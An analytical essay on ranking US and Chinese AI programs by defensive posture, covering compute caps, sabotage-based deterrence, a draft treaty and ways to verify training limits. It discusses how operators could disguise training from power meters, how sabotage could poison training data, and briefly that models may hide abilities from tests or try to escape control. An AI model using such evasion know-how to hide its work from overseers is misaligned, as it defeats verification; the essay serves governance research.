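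This is convincing only for comparisons between models. To attack anyone, a model also needs tools, access to particular systems and permission to act on them, and these can differ visibly between a program for defense and one for attack. A program for defense gives its models the source code of its own country's software, lets them propose patches for engineers to test, and reports flaws to the software's makers. A program for attack needs hidden servers abroad, stolen passwords, and ways into the other side's networks. Kokoshin and Larionov dealt with a similar difficulty by classifying whole postures instead of individual weapons.

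Secret access to a rival's power grid or water system is probably the closest equivalent in cyber operations to a tank division at the border. It is hard to explain as protection of one's own computers. In February 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt those networks in a conflict. China denied involvement. A defender who finds such access can remove it, and the attacker may need months or years to get back in.

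Skeptics can answer that the visible part of an AI program may be the easiest to change. A government can alter a model's permissions in minutes, whereas the Soviet Union took years to break up a tank army. Hidden access is slow to build but hard to find, as its five years in American networks suggest. So differences in access and permissions are better evidence of what a program is doing now than of what it could do next month.

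The terms "attack" and "defense" are least informative when applied to a research lead. A state can pursue one entirely in its own data centers, with its own staff, without touching a foreign network, and it would do much the same work to build better defenses.

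## A four-step ladder for AI programs, worked out

No published proposal seems to grade national AI programs by posture, as Kokoshin and Larionov graded armies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes nearest, with six stages through which the United States and China might reach a treaty. The two governments would first promise not to start AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems, negotiate and test limits, and bring the treaty into force. In the last two stages they would solve the remaining problems and build superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The stages describe an order in which trust might grow, but unlike the four variants for armies, they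 don't specify what each side could do to the other along the way.

The ladder below is therefore a construction, meant for testing whether the variants work for AI.

### Five quantities

Each step sets five terms. The first is the largest training run a program may carry out, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step by a computer. The second is what the finished model may be able to do, which is set separately because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They would prefer to limit abilities directly and treat limits on computing as the best available substitute. The other three terms are the military and cyber uses a government allows itself, what it may do if the other side breaks the rules, and the information it shares.

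In the table, a "decisive" capability is one that would let its owner dominate a rival whatever the rival did.

| | Step one: open race | Step two: no first use | Step three: restore the limits | Step four: no decisive program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | No limit | No limit | An agreed cap, no higher than the largest run so far | A much lower cap, and too few chips to exceed it quickly |
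| Model capability | No limit | No limit | Nothing that fails agreed danger tests, such as doing AI research without people | Well short of decisive |
| Military and cyber uses | Attack tools and hidden access to the rival's networks, ready at any time | The same tools, for use only after an attack | Defense, plus the means to disable a forbidden project | Defense and recovery |
| Response to a breach | Anything, including a first strike | Retaliation, or a faster program | Enough to stop the breach, and nothing more | Sanctions, tighter inspection and joint action |
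| Information shared | None | The pledge, emergency contacts and notice of the largest runs | Sites, chip numbers and every run near the cap | Continuous monitoring of chips and research |

Steps one and two differ mainly in what a government promises. Both involve the same data centers, models and attack tools, and a government could quickly drop its promise, so an observer would struggle to tell the steps apart. The Steppe Front's tanks at Kursk posed the same problem. The promise may still have some value, because a government that expects to be attacked first has a reason to spend money on surviving the attack.

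At step three, the cap plays the same role as the border in the third variant. If China exceeded the cap, the United States could still disable the forbidden run but, unlike at step two, could not start a larger one of its own.

Step four also removes the means, as in Glantz's version of the fourth variant.

### Whether a program can retaliate

Step two depends on the threat of retaliation, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this threat fails in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across all mental tasks. The paper starts with two nuclear powers. A first strike is worth making only if the prize is at least:

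(cost of striking + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) / chance of success

Suppose striking costs 5 and retaliation would do damage of 100. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying the other side's arsenal, a prize of about 17 is enough to justify it. If the chance is 10 percent, the prize has to be at least 950. A government can therefore make an attack on it less attractive by hiding or protecting its weapons.

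In the paper's AGI race, the winner dominates the loser in every field, so the loser has nothing to retaliate with. At a 10 percent chance of success, the same formula then gives a prize of 50 instead of 950. The winner could still lose control of its own system, but that would ruin the loser too, so the loser can't use it as a threat.

This argument depends on the assumption of total dominance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites an analysis by Coates concluding that powerful AI alone would probably not give a country a decisive strategic advantage. Dominance could also be partial. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes an AI lead that would let a state subdue its rivals but leave their nuclear deterrent intact from one that would also cancel the deterrent. In the first case, the loser could still retaliate against an attack on its survival, so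 step two would keep some of its force.

Retaliation also works better against some acts than others. A government can answer an attack on its power grid by attacking the other side's grid, but it has no equivalent answer to a rival that quietly trains a better model, because training a model isn't an attack. It can only try to overtake the rival, which returns both sides to something very like step one, or try to stop the training.

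### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) would stop the training. They argue that no great power will wait while a rival builds an AI that could dominate it or escape control, so any state that tries to build one should expect sabotage. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

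The sabotage would start covertly. Spies would learn what a project was doing, and then hackers or insiders would tamper with its training data or degrade the run so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, the attackers could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant. The next step would be missile strikes, and the last would be threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They present these steps mainly as a threat that should keep either side from trying for dominance, and they believe the threat already exists because data centers are hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally and could cost several hundred billion dollars.

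Governments would keep this balance steady with a few rules. They would make the order of escalation clear in advance, so that nobody would mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centers far from cities and give each other some view of what went on inside. They would also agree not to fortify the data centers, a rule modeled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each remained vulnerable to the other's attack.

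That is close to the opposite of mutual defensive superiority. Under MAIM, each side's attack has to stay stronger than the other's defense, at least for the largest AI projects. Good laboratory security, otherwise one of the more clearly defensive investments a country can make, could then weaken the deterrent.

MAIM doesn't fit on any one step of the ladder. It has no cap on training runs, and its limit on capability is unwritten because it depends on what the rival will tolerate. The preparations belong to step one, because a government that wants to sabotage a project at short notice needs access to the other side's networks beforehand. The purpose is closer to step three, because the attacker is supposed to disable a dangerous project, not seize the lead. The other side can see only some of the preparations and can't see the purpose, so it would have good reason to fear that the hidden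 access was there for a wider attack.

Other writers soon challenged the idea. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several replies, including a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack and a post by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work."

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic. It treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, since two governments that fear sabotage both slow down. But it expects the threat to delay advanced AI but not prevent it, and it warns of military escalation. Its best objection is that if AI projects become very hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable. The quiet early forms of sabotage could well disappear first, because the same AI that finds flaws in everyone's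 software can help a laboratory repair its own.

The United States does not yet seem organized for such a policy. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), no government office is responsible for extending deterrence to threats against AI. The paper suggests sorting hostile acts, such as stealing a model, sabotaging a data center or coercing an AI company's staff, by the response each deserves. It adds that governments usually keep their exact responses somewhat vague to preserve their freedom of action. A government can't fully do that and also make the order of escalation common knowledge, as Hendrycks and colleagues want.

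*Demonstrating Restraint* examines the same danger from the leader's side. It considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use an AI lead against them, giving them less reason to start a preventive war. On the ladder, this would be a move by one side away from step one. The paper does not claim that restraint is the best option. Its most useful observation is that rivals would have to trust the restraint only until the strategic situation changed, for instance because they had caught up. That lowers the standard of proof a good deal. But Soviet restraint at Khalkhin Gol lasted only until the danger in Europe had passed, so a rival would want to know what was going to change and when.

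### A treaty to stop short of superintelligence

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a moratorium on dangerous AI development, but their draft is much more detailed. It has fifteen articles, each with notes on precedents from arms control.

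The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Some models released before the draft appeared had already exceeded the limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips, because progress in either would let a smaller run produce a more dangerous model.

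Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more combined computing speed than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

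The article on breaches is much like the third variant. A government with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions," which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. It should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. It must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and stop once the threat is gone. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation.

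A nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep that last promise after an airstrike on its own soil. The review procedure would not help much. A council, at first made up of the United States and China, would examine each action afterward, but it decides by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. The limits on force might work better against a small country that defied both of them.

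The draft's cap and monitoring belong on step four, and its response to a breach belongs on step three. The chips are harder to place. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the banned level in about 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A country that expelled the inspectors could therefore break the cap the same day, although building a superintelligence would presumably take far longer. In the terms of the Kursk model, the tank armies would still exist, under guard. The draft acknowledges that if governments shut down the chips and the factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. It rejects that option to keep the benefits of existing AI, and on the view that monitoring can work.

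Hendrycks and colleagues had rejected a moratorium several months earlier because militaries want the capabilities it would ban, nobody could verify it, and the parties would cheat without a threat of force. The draft treaty addresses the second objection with inspectors and the third with Protective Actions. It has no answer to the first, and the paper proposing it concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The two seemingly opposed proposals both rely on attacks against data centers as a last resort. The main difference is that the treaty would specify beforehand exactly what governments must not do.

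### The United States and China

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company documents. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, in Memphis, Tennessee. That percentage is based on Epoch AI's figures of 81,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger (*Huawei Horinger*) and 1,112,000 for Colossus 2 (*Colossus 2*). Another Epoch AI count puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000, which would lower Horinger's share to about 5.5 percent.

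Comparing two sites is enough to show how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a decisive system needed a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP (an invented figure), and each site did the run alone with its chips at full rated speed. Real runs are slower, but that would affect both sites.

| Rule | Colossus 2 | Horinger | Ratio | Time for Colossus 2 | Time for Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1,112,000 | 81,000 | 14 to 1 | 105 days | 4.0 years |
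| Each site gives up half | 556,000 | 40,500 | 14 to 1 | 210 days | 7.9 years |
| Each site gives up 40,000 | 1,072,000 | 41,000 | 26 to 1 | 109 days | 7.8 years |
| Neither may exceed 81,000 | 81,000 | 81,000 | 1 to 1 | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |

Halving both sites leaves their ratio unchanged but makes runs take longer. Whether this helps China depends on how it plans to respond. If Chinese officials intend to stop a forbidden American run, they gain 105 days to notice it and act. If they intend to overtake it, they are worse off, because their own site would need almost eight years instead of four. Equal percentage cuts therefore suit step three better than step two. The worst rule for China is for each side to give up the same number of chips, because China would lose half of Horinger and gain only four days.

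A common ceiling of 81,000 would make the sites equal, but Colossus 2 would have to give up 93 percent of its chips and Horinger none. American officials would object, much as Soviet officials objected to trading 25,000 tanks for 800. They could propose a ceiling at the present size of Colossus 2, which would freeze the American site and in theory let the Chinese one grow to 14 times its size. In practice, the Chinese site would stay smaller for years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

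The cap on training runs in the draft treaty works differently from all four rules. At full speed, Colossus 2 would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 minutes and Horinger in three and a half hours. Under the cap, neither country could legally train a better model than the other by using more chips. But the times in the first row of the table would not change, so if both countries left the treaty on the same day, the United States would still have nearly all of its present advantage. China would probably want a ceiling on chips as well.

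Countries could also easily get around a ceiling on each site by building more sites or linking them, so negotiators would need to cap national totals. The gap is smaller at the national level. According to Epoch AI, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Jonathan Dean's 1988 plan set the first limit 10 percent below the weaker side's level. Applied to these shares, that limit would leave each country with 9 percentage points, so the United States would give up 63 of its 72 and China 1 of its 10.

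The Chinese total is uncertain, however. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there, but the estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is wider than the whole of Colossus 2 in the August count. A negotiator could lose more by accepting the wrong starting figure than by conceding several points on the size of the cuts.

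### Borders, suppliers and owners

Several lessons from the armies apply to AI with little change. Equal cuts can preserve an unstable relationship, a force kept for retaliation looks like one kept for attack, and a country that moves down the ladder alone takes a risk. Other lessons depend on features of armies that AI programs lack.

The most important difference is the border. An army in the third variant can do its work without leaving its own territory. At step three, the breach happens inside the rival's data center, so a government that wants to stop it by force has to act across the border. Its response may be limited in purpose, but to the other side it will look like an attack. A cap does have one advantage over a border, which is that two governments can write the same number into a treaty, whereas Japan and the Soviet Union had different maps in 1939.

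National programs also don't end neatly at a country's border. Epoch AI notes that American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China. If a Chinese company trains a model on American chips in Malaysia, three governments have some claim to control the run. The draft treaty makes each government responsible for its own part, including when a company in one country hires someone in another to operate chips in a third. That is sensible, but it means two rivals can't settle the matter between themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next country might catch up in only a couple of years. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had no comparable third competitor in Europe.

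The United States also sells AI chips to China, whereas NATO never sold tanks to the Warsaw Pact. In January 2026 the US government began allowing case-by-case sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so that would be enough for twelve sites like Horinger. American officials can therefore partly control how quickly China reaches any ceiling, which gives them something to offer in a negotiation. That control also gives Chinese officials a reason to doubt an agreement that would leave them dependent on American licenses.

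Private ownership changes who has to agree to cuts. Gorbachev could disband six tank divisions because they belonged to the state. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2 and shares them with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. An American president who promised to halve the site would need a law or a deal with the owner, and probably money. The paper proposing the draft treaty suggests that the government could take private chips under the Fifth Amendment, which requires fair compensation. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, so compensation for half of it might cost taxpayers around $18 billion.

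The chips also earn their owners money, which tanks never did. Gorbachev's cuts relieved the Soviet budget, but an AI company that gives up half its chips loses customers, and the government loses tax revenue. Economic pressure therefore works against cutting AI chips, at least while demand for AI lasts.

But private owners reveal more than the Soviet army did. Epoch AI based its estimate for Colossus 2 partly on a document that SpaceX filed with American regulators before selling shares to the public. The document gives the number of processors in each cluster at the site and the electric power they use.

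## Checking an AI program's step, and how fast it could leave it

As with the two armies in Germany, a rival can rely on a step only if conversion time is longer than detection time plus response time. For an AI program, detection time depends on what inspectors can see, and conversion time depends mostly on what the program has in storage.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors first have to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located about 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

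Satellites can find large data centers without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image search program that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Electricity records identify data centers less reliably, because a steady 10-megawatt load could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

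These limits apply to owners who are not hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out that a government is hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could count chips at these few factories and track them to declared data centers. They would then have to search only for chips that existed before the agreement. But Huawei's chips come from Chinese factories, so American inspectors would need access to those factories too. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how the two governments would check each other's counts.

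### Finding out what the chips are doing

Locating a data center doesn't show whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four claims that a government would have to prove: its declared training runs and model outputs are genuine, its models pass the agreed tests, its known data centers have no unexplained computing time, and it has no hidden data centers. A cheater needs to defeat the checks on only one of these claims.

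Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The table adds some other methods and gives their state at the end of 2026.

| Method | What it can show | State |
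|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 megawatts | In use |
| Visits by inspectors | Chip numbers, cabling, whether machines are off | Usable now, but labor-intensive |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Secret projects and false declarations | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Tests of finished models | Some dangerous abilities | In use, but a model may hide abilities |
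| Power meters | Training on chips declared for other work | Research |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips or leaving a site | Research |
| Security features in chips | Which program and model a chip ran | Some on sale, but not proven against a major power |

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data-center computing, but that about five years of serious effort could probably make this possible. They thought engineers might build and install devices outside the chips within months, while new features inside the chips would take several years to spread. They expected checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years, because armies will not let a rival examine the weapons closely.

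Power metering is one example of progress in detecting AI training. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with this cycle, and serving users doesn't produce the same steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows the rhythm even when it drifts. Using a meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second, the software detected at least 96 percent of the training runs that nobody tried to hide.

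An operator can disguise the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each cycle. In the most successful attempt, this hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still detected at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, disguised training also took 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result.

The results are promising, but the power data came from a simulation, and other equipment with a similar cycle can set off a false alarm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from a real Nvidia H200, which is more realistic but still far from a data center with thousands of chips. Inspectors also can't tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one from a meter alone, so they would need records as well at step three, where a program may still train models below the cap.

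A developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data and code. Inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and check that the results match. The data center would hand over a short digital fingerprint of each file during the run, so that the developer couldn't invent records later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would fingerprint all traffic entering or leaving a site. The design is only schematic, and it does nothing about undeclared sites.

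The records would contain valuable secrets, so Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data center that both governments build and guard. It would run the checks on the secret files and release only the results. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a small version that already works. In a demonstration, the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a piece of test code together and ran it on one another's private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks companies could use the method widely now for commercial models, but he would not count on it to withstand an attack by the United States or China.

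Inspectors and employees can fill some of the gaps. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could begin physical inspections now, although inspectors can't watch everything constantly. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible checks on research, including resident auditors like the inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also cites the US financial regulator's whistleblower program, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Such rewards should work best against large projects, which need people to run the chips, supply the power and fix the faults, whereas a theft or a secret copy may involve only one or two people.

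### Three quick ways out

The verification studies focus on detection and contain little about how long a program would need to leave its limits, so the estimates here are rough. They reuse the invented figure of 10²⁸ FLOP for a training run that produces a decisive system.

The first way is to restart a paused run. Developers save a model's state regularly because chips fail often. Meta reported in 2024 that faults and maintenance had interrupted its Llama 3 training 466 times in 54 days, yet the chips were doing useful training more than 90 percent of the time. If the chips, data and staff are still in place, a paused run could probably resume within a day. The time needed to finish it would depend on how far it had got before the pause.

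A program could also move chips from serving users to training a new model. Most chips that run a finished model can also train one, although some would need faster connections between them. Where those connections already exist, the switch might take a few days. Users would notice a complete shutdown at once, so an operator who wanted secrecy would move only some of the chips. At full rated speed, a fifth of Colossus 2 would need about 525 days for the hypothetical training run, compared with 105 days for the whole site.

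Copying a finished model is much faster than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send that in under half an hour, and a pocket-sized drive could hold it. A few dozen H100 chips could run one copy. Using the model for a national research program would take many more, but its owner would no longer need to train anything.

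The table applies the time condition to these cases, assuming that inspectors need 7 days to recognize a breach at a declared site and that the other government needs 45 days to respond.

| Breach | Conversion time | Detection plus response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New run on all of Colossus 2 | 105 days | 52 days | 53 days |
| Run restarted there when half finished | 53 days | 52 days | 1 day |
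| Run restarted there when 90 percent finished | 11 days | 52 days | -41 days |
| Finished model copied from storage | 1 day | 52 days | -51 days |
| New run at Horinger | 1,445 days | 52 days | 1,393 days |

A cap on new training therefore does little about a forbidden model that already exists, like the divisions that the Soviets sent to Manchuria.

An agreement could require laboratories to delete unfinished runs and dangerous models before it takes effect, but a laboratory could delete a model in front of inspectors and still keep a perfect copy. The destruction of tanks was easier to verify because governments could watch one another cut them up, and a destroyed tank left no duplicate. Inspectors might get more assurance from controlling the chips that could run the model, especially if it needs a large data center to be dangerous.

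### How better algorithms erode a compute limit

A limit written in FLOP gets weaker as researchers learn to train better models with less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from language models published between 2012 and 2023, that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At eight months per halving, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. To keep the same restriction, negotiators would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4.4 × 10²² over those three years.

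In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) use training compute as a proxy for risk, as the draft treaty does. But Koopmanschap and Barten found that the four proposals that gave a cap ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so the loosest permits a training run a thousand times larger than the strictest.

Progress in algorithms also makes hidden sites more useful. This table shows how long such a site would take to do the equivalent of the invented 10²⁸ FLOP run if its chips ran at full rated speed.

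| Hidden site | Today | In three years, if the need halves every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 32 years | 5.4 years | 1.4 years | 80 days |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 3.2 years | 197 days | 52 days | 8 days |

Today a hidden site of 10,000 would be a poor way to build a decisive system, but at the central rate it could be a serious threat within three years. Negotiators would have to lower the cap regularly, and each time inspectors would have to look for smaller sites, which are harder to see.

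Governments might slow this process by restricting research as well as chips. Restrictions on research are hard to check, because small experiments can produce important ideas. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations used in two leading models from 2024. Nobody could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers still need bigger clusters to find out which ones matter.

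Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, the eight-month halving time would become 80 months. Three years into the ban, the smaller hidden site would still need more than 23 years. Progress might not slow that much, since AI systems could do some of the research without human staff who could report it.

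AI already appears to be speeding up research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. If algorithms alone improved twice as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing power needed would halve every four months. But Anthropic has much more computing power for experiments than a program at step four would have.

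### What METR's doubling time implies

METR also measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months for mostly software tasks. At that rate, the length would double about 3.3 times in a year, a roughly tenfold increase.

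This is a good reason to set limits soon on programs that have none. If two governments negotiate for a year and the trend continues, the models they then have to regulate will handle tasks ten times as long as at the start. Tests also go out of date quickly. Task length would grow by about 21 percent between monthly tests, and inspectors who came once a year could miss the whole tenfold rise.

METR measured public models from companies that were free to add chips and train longer, so the figure does not show how fast a program would improve under a compute cap. It also doesn't mean that the computing needed for a dangerous model falls tenfold each year.

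A model that can complete tasks ten times as long is also not necessarily ten times as dangerous. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on work requiring judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares trend-based estimates of task length with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's records and 41 times those in Google's.

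The growth rate seems more reliable than the exact task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the task lengths too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. A treaty that banned models above a particular task length would be subject to the same error.

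### What outsiders can judge today

No agreement yet gives a foreign government the access these checks would need. For now, outsiders depend largely on what AI companies choose to show them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in early in 2026.

That October, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might pursue aims nobody intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the review "relatively lightweight." They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to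 cause one. They doubted that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside, so a government that relies on published reports could overestimate a company's monitoring.

METR had far more access for its next review. It covered AI's ability to do AI research, which step three limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days after July 15, and in the earlier example Colossus 2 could have finished the whole forbidden run in that time.

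That comparison is somewhat unfair, because METR was writing a careful assessment and had no duty to sound an alarm. Permanent inspectors could be quicker. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that since October six METR staff have had much the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk team, and that the company can't veto their published analysis. Anthropic could still remove confidential information from the November review, but METR could disclose the removal.

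Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is understaffed and has close social ties to the industry, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. Officials in Beijing would object even more strongly, since they would hardly accept an American nonprofit's word about an American company. They would want their own inspectors, or at least some they had helped to choose.

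The ladder's compute limits are easier to verify than its capability limits, even though the capabilities are what a rival fears. Counting chips or checking whether a run stayed below a cap is much easier for an auditor than certifying that a model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control.

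The American arrangements are new and voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by January 31. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Their work may give the US government a clearer view of its own industry, but the accord gives other governments no right to see the findings.

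Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, ask for access to its source code and restrict its sale in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training reaches 10²⁵ FLOP or the developer learns that it will.

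That notice is the closest current law comes to the exchange of information at step two. But the Act excludes systems built solely for military or national security purposes, and it generally doesn't cover research before a model goes on the market. A secret government project, which would worry a rival most, could fall entirely outside the Act.

### Whether the warning would be long enough

The pessimistic case rests on the fastest ways a government could leave its step. If a dangerous model is already in storage, the government only has to copy it or switch it on, and even perfect inspectors could give a rival no more than a day's notice. A nearly finished training run is almost as bad. The 45 days allowed for a response may also be optimistic, since a government would have to believe the evidence, confront the other side and agree on a response with its allies. That can take a long time,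 as Ukraine's slow response in early 2022 showed.

A government could respond faster by preparing in advance. At step four, that might mean agreeing on sanctions and protecting computer networks. At step three, it could mean keeping the ability to sabotage a data center, which the other side would fear.

The more hopeful case assumes that nobody has a finished dangerous model when the agreement begins and that building one takes enormous computing power. A program then has to use chips in large, known sites or secretly gather a great many others. The roughly one million unaccounted-for chips could together finish the invented run in about 117 days, but they would use about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Their owner could divide them among a hundred smaller sites, though each would need power, staff and a connection to the rest. Harack and colleagues deliberately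 assume that developers will learn to train models this way with little loss of efficiency.

The hopeful case is stronger at present, at least for new training runs. A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to finish one, and inspectors would have that long to find it. But if the computing needed keeps halving every eight months, the same site could finish an equivalent run in 52 days by the end of 2029. That is exactly the time the example allows for detection and response, and inspectors would have to find the site within the first week.
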